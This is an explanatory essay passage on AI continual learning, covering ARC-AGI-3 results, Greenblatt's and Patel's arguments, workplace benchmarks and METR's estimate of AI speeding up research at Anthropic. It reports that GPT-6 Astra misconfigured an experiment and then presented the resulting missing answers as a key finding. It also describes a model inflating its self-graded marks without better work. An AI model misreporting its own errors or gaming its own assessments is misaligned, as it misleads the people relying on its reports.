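The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It consists of 135 turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal and then plan how to reach it. The benchmark scores each level by how few actions the player needs:

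score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needs 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Only actions that change the game count, so thinking longer between them doesn't lower a model's score. The next table combines The Decoder's figures for March with later ones from ARC Prize's *Results* and the foundation's analysis of GPT-6 Astra.

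| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its notes | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its reasoning | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

Part of the rise came from letting models remember what they had worked out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official test software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to reinterpret the game each turn. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote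 a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepted the change. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objects to software built for the benchmark but not to general settings that any customer can use.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two arrangements for a stronger model. When Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much it reasoned. When it kept its reasoning, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning level. Its notes were precise, with a shorthand for object positions and planned moves, but they evidently left out much of what it had worked out. This supports Patel's point about written instructions. It also shows that a model can avoid much of this loss of information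 without changing its weights, at least within one game.

Astra also learned efficiently. It used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation, which had tested roughly 500 members of the public, had expected people to remain more efficient than AI.

ARC Prize doesn't consider this AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work. The games are also short. Human testers attempted about nine in a 90-minute session, so the benchmark measures learning over minutes and doesn't require a model to remember anything the next day. Companies can also train models on similar puzzles, and 25 of the games are public. The ability also isn't widespread. In October, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%, and an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%.

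The strongest models now learn quickly within a session, but the agent tests of 2026, which used older models, found modest gains from one task to the next. For now, the measured weakness is more in keeping and building on what a model learns than in learning something new.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. He agreed with much of it, including the claim that companies could not automate most white-collar work without further AI progress, and also expected dramatic change around 2032. But he thought reinforcement learning could resemble the way people learn.

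Greenblatt thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Sometimes a colleague tells them how it went, and sometimes they judge the result themselves. An AI could do the same, using reinforcement learning to adjust, but it would currently learn less well than a person for two reasons.

One is poor self-verification. A learner needs to judge its own work in a way that stays accurate even when it trains to score well on those judgements. Suppose the insurance firm's assistant judges its letters partly by how polite they sound. If it trains on that judgement, it may write increasingly polite letters that don't answer the customer's question.

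The other is low sample efficiency, which means the assistant improves less from each example than a person would. This matters most when feedback is rare, as it is for the lawyer with six big cases a year.

Greenblatt thought both of these were differences of degree, and said that AI was improving at both. If so, continual learning may be solved gradually, without a single breakthrough. Models would need fewer examples each year and make fewer mistakes in judging their own work, until the difference from people stopped mattering. He also thought progress might come from better in-context learning instead of frequent changes to the weights, and the ARC-AGI-3 results are consistent with that.

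He added that something other than weak learning was holding AI back on most useful tasks. In mid-2025, models could not match software engineers who had three hours for a task, usually because the models were poor at acting independently or got confused. More experience of the project would not have helped much. Companies could therefore gain more by working on other things, which was why they had not put more effort into learning from use. Greenblatt thought ordinary fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning would probably suffice for Patel's own tasks, but nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product.

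That part of the reply is somewhat weaker now. GPT-6 Astra can complete software tasks that take a person about a week, so confusion over a three-hour task is no longer the usual limit. As the other weaknesses shrink, a lack of local knowledge probably causes a larger share of the remaining failures. Greenblatt may have been right about the main obstacle in 2025, and Patel's argument may describe late 2026 better than it described the time when he made it.

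### A human lifetime and a training run

Greenblatt also compared the computation involved in human and machine learning. He put a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations and said that companies would soon be doing training runs of 10²⁷:

10²⁷ / (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300

Such a run would use as much computation as about 3,300 human lifetimes, or 100,000 years of experience if a lifetime is 30 years. The estimate for the brain is equivalent to about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly a third of the peak speed of one H100 chip.

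If an AI learned as much from each example as the best human learners and used no more computation than a brain to do so, 3,300 lifetimes' worth of computation would almost immediately make it far more capable than any person. Greenblatt concluded that AI with human-level learning efficiency would not stay near human level for long, unless it needed much more computation per example than a brain does.

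He therefore expected AI to automate AI research fully before it could learn on the job as well as the best people. It would make up for inefficient learning with many practice environments, heavy computation where feedback was scarce, and far more data than any person sees. A company can also train a model once and run many copies of it.

The ratio is very uncertain, because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude. If the brain's true computing power were a hundred times higher than assumed, the run would still contain about 33 lifetimes. A larger difficulty is that computation alone would not let a system learn what 3,300 people learn in their lives. It would also need something like their variety of useful experience, and a way to combine it all in one model.

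Extra computation also helps little with knowledge that exists in only one place. Suppose the claims handler can recognise a type of fraud after 20 cases and the assistant needs 2,000. If 200 insurers each see 20 cases a year and pool their records, they collect 4,000 a year, and the assistant can learn the pattern within months. If only one clinic commits this fraud and only one firm deals with it, there are only 20 cases, too few for the assistant. Greenblatt's argument works best for knowledge that many workplaces share, and Patel's for knowledge specific to one workplace. Nobody has measured how much of a typical job depends on each kind.

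### Would better learning be enough?

Some sceptics think that even an AI that never stopped learning would learn too slowly. The essay *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, from late 2025, bases this objection on AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The essay very generously assumes that a professional player has played for 16 hours a day from birth to age 35. That adds up to 23 years of nonstop play, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much.

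The essay argues that larger training runs cannot make up such a difference. The electricity alone would be prohibitive, and for many skills the data don't exist. There are hardly any recordings of psychotherapy or private business negotiations, for instance. Opponents and markets also change, so a system that needs thousands of times more examples than a person would always be learning about past conditions. For these reasons, the essay puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000.

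AlphaStar is a poor guide to current models, however. It knew only StarCraft, whereas a new human player has years of general experience. A language model also starts with a great deal of knowledge from pretraining, and Astra needed only half as many actions as a typical person to complete a new game. The mathematical results of 2026 have since disproved the essay's claim that no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any academic field. Odds of less than 1 in 1,000 are therefore hard to defend.

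Part of the objection remains. Pretraining uses vastly more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and results on small puzzle games don't show that a model can learn psychotherapy from a handful of patients. Models may again need far more data than people do to learn skills that resemble nothing in their training data.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting, has a different reason to doubt that continual learning alone would bring AGI sooner. In late 2025 he argued that pretraining gives models broad but fairly shallow abilities, while reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can produce superhuman abilities, but only in the narrow skills that developers choose to train. In his view, developers lack a way to make these superhuman abilities as broad as the ones from pretraining. An assistant that remembered its work would be more useful to its employer, but it wouldn't necessarily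 gain deep new skills.

He made an exception for one kind of continual learning, in which AI systems set up their own reinforcement learning whenever they need a new skill. Without that, he didn't expect continual learning to produce AGI between 2026 and 2028. It might still contribute indirectly by making AI useful enough to pay for the much larger training systems planned for the end of the decade. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores suggests that general abilities have improved faster than his argument implied, although it doesn't show whether the improvement came from a general method or from practice on similar games.

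### Evidence that would separate these views

A six-month trial could test Patel's claim directly. The insurance firm would start its assistant and several newly hired claims handlers on the same day, then compare them each month with a fresh copy of the assistant that had no experience of the firm. If weak learning is the main obstacle, the assistant should do well at first and then fall behind as the people improve. If it is already behind in the first week and the gap hardly changes, some other weakness matters more.

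The firm could then give the fresh copy the complete record of those six months. If the copy immediately performed as well as the experienced handlers, it would have lacked only memory. If it still misjudged new kinds of claim, that would support Sutskever's view that the problem is generalisation. Keeping Astra's reasoning raised its scores in ten-minute games so much that memory was clearly the limit in those games, but there is no equivalent result for months of work.

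To test whether the gap is one of degree, researchers could count how many examples successive models need to learn a skill absent from their training, such as recognising macrophages on one laboratory's slides. Greenblatt's account predicts that this number will fall steadily towards the number humans need, while the data-efficiency objection predicts that it will stay far higher. To test self-verification, researchers could train a model on its own assessments while outside experts graded the same work without the model seeing their marks. If the model's marks kept rising and the experts' did not, the model would be learning to raise its own marks without improving its work.

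Testing Nesov's doubt would instead require checking whether a model that learns from use becomes very good at tasks for which nobody built a practice environment. Company spending would offer indirect evidence. If developers stopped buying environments for office skills and their models kept improving at those skills anyway, that would suggest, by Patel's December 2025 argument, that human-like learning was close.

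His first bet will also provide evidence by the end of 2028. If an AI can do a small firm's taxes from start to finish by then, but is no better at the second year's return than at the first, then at least some complicated office work doesn't need human-like learning.

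## What could AI with human-level reasoning but weaker online learning do?

An AI that reasons at least as well as people but learns less well from experience would do best at work that someone can check quickly and explain fully in writing. People would keep an advantage in jobs where workers become more valuable over months or years. The strongest models of late 2026 already fit this description in mathematics and parts of programming. In most other office work, they still do worse than people on the first day, before any difference in learning could matter.

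### Millennium Prize problems and a video editor

Mathematics suits such an AI best. By October 2026, OpenAI's models had solved dozens of leading open problems, including a Millennium Prize problem. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) lists among recent breakthroughs a computer-checkable proof of a more general form of the hypothesis and progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, which is the highest score the tier can measure.

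Proving a theorem doesn't require a model to remember its work from last month. A theorem means the same thing to everyone, the background is in the published literature, and software can check each step of a formal proof.

Yet GPT-6, as Patel says, still cannot be his video editor. Part of the difficulty is that the editor has to make the video Patel wants, for an audience whose tastes the editor has learned from earlier episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 had more freedom when the business professor Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked it for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers and let it choose the subject and style. From that one prompt it made a film entirely in code, which he judged to be about as good as a human expert could make in the same way.

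Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI". He defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He thinks the model almost meets this definition but is still much worse than people at important parts of many tasks. His definition is easier to meet than one that requires AI to do virtually all cognitive work, because it excludes dealing with other people and, as he says, most actual jobs.

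### Tests of reliability and real work

Kelly and colleagues at Google designed Humanity's First Exam to measure how often models fail at things most people find easy. It has 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four closely related questions. One question shows a picture of a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and all the questions in a family. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

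These results exaggerate how often models fail at ordinary questions, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models got wrong at least once in four attempts. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports that models improved significantly on the exam over six months. But even a small error rate matters when a job has many steps. If the insurance firm's assistant gets each step right 97% of the time and a claim takes 20 steps, it will complete 54% of claims without a mistake, assuming that errors are independent and nobody catches them.

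Models are also inconsistent on professional material. One benchmark asks questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. The model's success rate on a single attempt was about 91% if it was equally likely to get every question right (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625), but 62.5% if it always got some questions right and never got the others. An analyst who cannot tell which answers are right has to check them all.

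Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six leading models tasks that Epoch AI does regularly, in five categories that included graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they expect of human staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. This doesn't mean that they could do 65% of the group's work. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back all of these results if a person had submitted them. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1, asked for a graphic and given many examples of the group's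 style, produced a cluttered chart where an Epoch AI designer would have made a simple one.

Neither mistake was mainly due to a lack of experience at Epoch AI. Fable 5.1 had access to the style examples, and a careful researcher would have spotted the faulty limit on her first day. The models were worse at open-ended judgement than at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, so a perfect memory would have solved only part of the problem. Newer models did not change the overall result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others in November, and none met the standard for an employee.

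A broader test, the Remote Labor Index, uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's finished work with a paid professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 achieved the July score, while Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

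Newer models would probably do better, but a score of 16.1% means failing about five projects out of six. Freelancers often know little about a new client, so the AI's lack of long experience in one workplace probably explains few of these failures. On this evidence, AI's performance at office work in late 2026 is some way from the intermediate scenario, in which the AI starts out at least as good as a person and falls behind only later.

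### Which jobs would suit such a system

In the intermediate scenario, the AI would make fewer first-day mistakes. How well it did a job would then depend on three features of the work.

The work this kind of AI could do depends partly on how quickly someone can check the results. Fast checks let developers train a model on millions of attempts and let the model try again when it fails. If a decision's result takes a year to appear, neither is possible, and the employer also takes longer to discover that the AI is doing badly.

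Another factor is how much of the necessary knowledge is local and unwritten. A model can read a tax code, but it can't look up why a client left in 2019 if only a senior partner remembers. Even a brilliant newcomer starts at a disadvantage in a job that depends on such knowledge, and an AI that learns weakly would stay at that disadvantage.

Repetition can favor either the employee or the AI. An employee who does a task hundreds of times a month gets a lot of practice, which is an advantage over an AI that learns less from experience. But the employer also has more reason to write detailed instructions and collect examples, which help the AI. When nobody has done a task before, the employee has no practice either, so good reasoning and wide reading matter more. An AI could therefore be better at answering an unusual legal question than at handling a weekly meeting with a familiar client.

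The table applies these features to five kinds of work. The last column is a judgement about the intermediate scenario, not a measurement.

| Work | How soon results are clear | Local, unwritten knowledge | Repetition | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | As soon as software checks the proof | Almost none | Each problem is new | AI does most of it |
| Basic charts | At a glance | Little | Every week | AI does most of it |
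| Insurance claims | Some at once, others after months | Moderate | Hundreds a month | AI settles ordinary claims, and people take the odd ones |
| Editing one person's videos | After days, and partly a matter of taste | A lot | Every week | A person does it with AI tools |
| A law firm's biggest cases | After years | A lot | A few a year | AI does the research, and people decide strategy |

AI research, the most consequential job in this scenario, includes tasks from every row of the table. A program can measure within minutes whether new code runs faster, but it may take a year to find out whether a line of research was worth pursuing.

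### When an improving employee overtakes the AI

Suppose a new claims handler settles 60% of claims without a mistake in her first week and gradually approaches 90%. A simple formula for her accuracy after t months is:

H(t) = 90 − 30 × e^(−t/3)

She reaches about 79% after three months and 86% after six. The AI assistant starts at 75% and stays there. She overtakes it when H(t) = 75:

30 × e^(−t/3) = 15, so t = 3 × ln 2 ≈ 2.1 months

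Up to that point, the assistant has settled more claims correctly. If both handle the same number of claims each month, her total of correct settlements passes the assistant's after 4.8 months. An employer comparing the two would therefore choose the assistant after one month but the woman after six.

The result depends heavily on where the assistant starts:

| Assistant's accuracy | She overtakes it after | Her total passes its total after |
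|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.1 months | 4.8 months |
| 80% | 3.3 months | 8.5 months |
| 85% | 5.4 months | 18 months |
| 90% or more | Never | Never |

An AI that never learns can therefore be the better choice in a job that people usually leave within a year and a half. At 85%, it would have settled more claims than most employees by the time they left.

Weak learning would protect people's jobs mostly where mistakes are expensive. Suppose the handler costs $30 a claim, the assistant costs $3, and each mistake costs the firm another $100. At her best, the handler gets 10% of claims wrong, so her average cost per claim is $30 + 0.10 × $100 = $40. The assistant gets 25% wrong, so its average is $3 + 0.25 × $100 = $28, and it stays cheaper however long she works there. If a mistake costs $1,000, her average at her best is $130 and the assistant's is $253, and she becomes cheaper after about 2.7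 months.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a real test that comes close to this comparison. People and AI agents play the same obscure board game up to ten times. They have to discover its 21 objectives for themselves, and only the better of the last two games counts. The agents may keep notes between games. The researchers measure how much an agent has learned by subtracting its score when limited to two games from its score when allowed ten.

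In July 2026 the difference was close to zero or negative, like the flat line in the example. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra games in one version of the test, and other leading models had gained two or three. GPT-6 Astra's average score was higher than the median person's. So the best models now improve at least a little with extra games, even though their weights are frozen.

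But the test covers a much shorter period than six months. A game takes an experienced person two to four hours, so ten games amount to about a week of work. When the researchers tried 18 games over the summer, the extra practice had little effect. An outside audit found that the notes written by agents of that time often contained contradictions and were filled with anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. Epoch AI has since seen more capable models write better notes.

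### Copies, written records and new versions

Copying a trained AI can make up for some of this weakness. In the example, a new claims handler makes many more mistakes while learning than an experienced one would. At 300 claims a month, the formula gives a difference of about 270 mishandled claims. A firm that hires 100 new handlers would therefore mishandle about 27,000 extra claims, and about 270 more each time it replaces someone who leaves. Once an AI has learned the job, whether from its developers' training or from a year of corrected notes, every copy the firm runs can start at the same level.

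Copies can also pool what they learn. One handler would need almost 11 months to see the 3,200 claims needed to detect a five-point benefit from asking for an extra document. A hundred copies of the assistant would see them in about three days, and all of them could then use a good note about the result.

Pooling can also spread mistakes. If one copy draws a false conclusion and the software shares it, every copy makes the same mistake the next morning. A hundred people make different mistakes, and some of them notice their colleagues' errors. Identical copies are more likely to miss the same errors, such as the badly set up experiment that GPT-6 Astra failed to recognize as its own mistake.

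Having many copies also helps with large projects. An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system from scratch. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, it coordinated more than 1,000 other agents for eight days and produced a working system that starts up on a laptop. If 1,000 agents had all run the whole time, they would have worked 192,000 hours, or nearly a century of full-time work for one person. This approach suits software because agents can build parts separately and test them. Using more agents would not improve the editing of Patel's next video if none of them knew what he liked.

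Employers could also compensate by writing more down. The insurance firm could record its meetings, ask handlers to explain unusual decisions and keep every appeal letter in one searchable place. This would turn some unwritten knowledge into text that a model could use. But it would take time from the people who know the most, and they may not be able to explain their own judgement. In the agent tests of 2026, even a full history brought only modest gains.

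New versions of a model arrive every few months and start at a higher level. In the example, starting at 85% instead of 75% would keep the assistant ahead of the handler for 5.4 months instead of 2.1. But each version's training ends well before its release. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists June 2026 as Fable 5.2's knowledge cutoff, five months before its release. A new version also has no more information about the insurance firm than the old one, unless the firm's records were in its training data.

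It may even be worse in some respects. Zvi wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, a weakness he had thought models were past. A firm that has spent months adjusting its instructions to one model may have to adjust them again for the next.

### Effects on employment

The number of jobs such systems would replace is much less certain than what they could do. None of the tests above measures employment, and a model can complete some of a worker's tasks without replacing the worker. The clearest case of automation in Hong and colleagues' study is a small one, basic chart-making. They dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step of its daily work, but Hong and colleagues do not report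 that anyone lost a job.

They also observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores, and suggest that a person still has to find and fix the mistakes in work that meets only 65% of the requirements. If so, employment would change little while models improved from meeting 30% of the requirements to 90%, but could change quickly once models passed the standard for many tasks at about the same time.

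The Remote Labor Index can help show how checking reduces the savings from AI. Suppose a client first gives every project to an AI that succeeds 16.1% of the time, and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. If checking the AI's work costs 10% as much as hiring the freelancer, and the AI itself costs almost nothing, the client saves about 6% of the cost of using freelancers for everything. If checking costs more than 16.1%, the client loses money by using the AI. Clients would save more if they could tell in advance which projects suited the AI, or could use parts of its failed attempts. The index doesn't measure how often clients could do either, so its score is not a forecast of lost work.

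Employment statistics would measure the effect on jobs more directly, but it is hard to separate AI's effect from that of interest rates, overseas competition and other influences on hiring. The statistics also don't show how the work within a job changes. If the insurance firm's handlers checked the assistant's decisions instead of making their own, the number of handlers might stay the same at first.

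In 2025, Patel guessed that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped. He based this on his own experience with much weaker models, so the equivalent number for the models of late 2026 is probably higher.

### What would change once learning improved

An assistant that learned as well as the claims handler would start ahead of her and stay ahead. In his 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Patel argued that copies of one AI doing different jobs across the economy could also combine what they learned, which people cannot do, so a single system would in effect be learning every job in the world. He thought such a system might quickly become superintelligent without further improvement in its algorithms. Greenblatt noted that this might take longer if efficient learning needed a lot of computing power.

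Patel considered the business consequences in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published in August 2026. At present, a programmer can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code without losing anything. If the AI had learned from months of work at a firm, changing supplier would be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a new one. AI companies could then charge much higher prices.

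Firms would try to avoid being tied to one supplier, but the alternative might be an AI that didn't improve. Patel expects AI companies to subsidize customers who let models train on their work, especially if it is difficult and valuable. They might also keep their best models from customers who refuse. The company with the best model would attract the most demanding work, learn the most from it and move further ahead.

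This last prediction assumes that an AI company can combine what its models learn from different customers. Patel acknowledges that merging many customers' updated versions may be harder than updating one, although he expects someone to solve the problem. If merging remained difficult, an AI might become very good at one firm's work without helping other firms, and the leading company would gain less.

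Patel also expects AI systems to become more varied. He counts fewer than five prominent ones today, all similar because their training data is similar. Systems that learned from different work would develop in different ways. They would be less likely to share blind spots but harder for outsiders to test, since two copies of the same product could behave differently. He also opposes locking in AI safety regulation now, because many proposals assume that a model stops changing once it is released, and he thinks nobody knows what the technology will look like even in a year.

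### Why the scenario could be brief or last for years

Some recent research supports the view that the intermediate period will be short. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that methods which update a model's weights may be closer to working than most people assume. Results from Epoch AI's board game also suggest that models with frozen weights got better at learning from their own notes over only a few months. In a June 2025 comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2028 AI would learn on the job as people do, compared with Patel's estimate of 2032. Kokotajlo expected automated research to speed up the necessary discoveries.

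The period of weaker online learning could last much longer if results from short tests don't carry over to months of real work. Even a successful method would reach some jobs sooner than others. However good the algorithm, learning from insurance claims that a firm can check within a day is easier than learning from lawsuits that take years. An insurance firm might have an assistant that learned like an employee several years before a law firm did. Companies would also have to make personal versions affordable and find ways to test a model that changes every day.

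The intermediate scenario might also never fully occur. Today's models still have weaknesses in judgement and reliability that have little to do with memory. If developers solved online learning before fixing these weaknesses, AI would improve with experience but still reason less well than people in many fields.

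## Could automated AI research close the learning gap quickly?

Automated research could close the gap quickly if AI can do that research without first learning on the job as people do. Daniel Kokotajlo relied on this argument in his June 2025 reply to Patel, when he gave even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. As of late 2026, AI is clearly speeding up research at one leading company, Anthropic, but it is much less clear that the speed-up extends to research on learning on the job.

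### How narrow skill might lead to better learning

Automated research could close the learning gap quickly, the argument goes, because much of AI research has results that a program can score, and AI already does this kind of work best. For example, a program can measure how well a newly trained network predicts text it has not seen. Models can practise such work millions of times, so they could become excellent AI researchers while remaining poor video editors. A company would then run thousands of copies to search for better architectures, training data and learning methods. If the copies found a method that let models learn from experience as well as people do, the gap would close, even though the copies themselves could not learn that well.

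Kokotajlo thought that notes, regular retraining and lessons pooled between copies would be enough for automated AI researchers. This assumption is the weakest step in the argument if research depends on local knowledge as much as other jobs do. But research differs from handling insurance claims because researchers write down much of what they do, in code, logs and papers, and they can run experiments to settle questions within hours that would otherwise depend on someone's experience.

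Patel came round to a similar view. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By 13 November, he thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He expected superintelligence by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. He defines superintelligence as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, a higher standard than AGI.

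AI's progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind more than anything else. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Toby Ord objected that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

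He also argues that AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, while an AI company wants cheaper training or a more capable model and will use a method that nobody can explain. So trying thousands of combinations of known ideas would be far more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

Patel's example is the transformer. Many researchers had seen the advantages of attention before the 2017 transformer paper, and Sholto Douglas believes someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A sustained search through combinations of existing ideas might have found it. However, it is much easier to see which ideas to combine after someone has done it, and one example doesn't show that researchers could find a better way of learning by combining ideas they already have.

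### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, which studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, staff surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own.

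METR's main measurement was the 1.9-fold acceleration (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) in Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. It may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

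After weighing this and other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

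Anthropic's employees report a much larger effect on their own work. The Indian Express says that users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from interviews and informal Slack polls. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticised an earlier survey of this kind for leaving out basic details, such as the question asked and how long people spent answering it.

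Staff also told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, and less by doing research on its own. Anthropic's researchers can therefore supply the local knowledge that the models lack. The doubling shows that AI with weak online learning can make human researchers much faster, but not that it could replace them. METR saw some signs that fully independent contributions by AI would soon play a larger role.

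Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR wrote about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

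The redactions matter most for METR's finding that no shortage of ideas, data or computing power seemed likely to stop progress over the next 12 months. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the finding as a sign that further acceleration is likely, and notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of the possible bottlenecks. METR has little confidence in its current view of the bottlenecks, though, because its understanding of them changed several times as new data arrived.

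METR also says the estimate may be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, or too high because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The index consists mainly of tasks with checkable answers. Learning a job over six months is not such a task, so progress on it could be slower than progress on the index.

### Choosing which experiments to run

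AI can write research code quickly, but that helps only if someone chooses good experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight research problems and kept them secret so that models could not train on them. They also published a similar problem as an example, in which the task is to choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The aim is to make a small model predict text as well as possible in all nine.

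In each attempt, a model or a human expert describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same in every attempt, then writes the code, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the result. The cycle repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human standard.

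The main measure is how much computation each side needs to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's chip time / model's chip time

If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip time, and an expert's attempt cost $9,123. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

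The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly. The margin by which the best models' final scores beat a simple starting solution has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no recent acceleration. Models now reach an expert's result much sooner, but their progress beyond that result has been slower. Online learning is an unsolved problem with no expert's result to reach, so the slower trend may be the better guide.

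The experiments also depended on a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and the comparison favored the experts, who had seen their scores. Models usually built their own tests instead, though Claude Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

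Models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions had none either, and 72% of them combined existing methods, so the result doesn't show that AI is worse than experts at inventing new ways of learning. It may only show that 40 hours of computing on one chip is too little for either to invent much.

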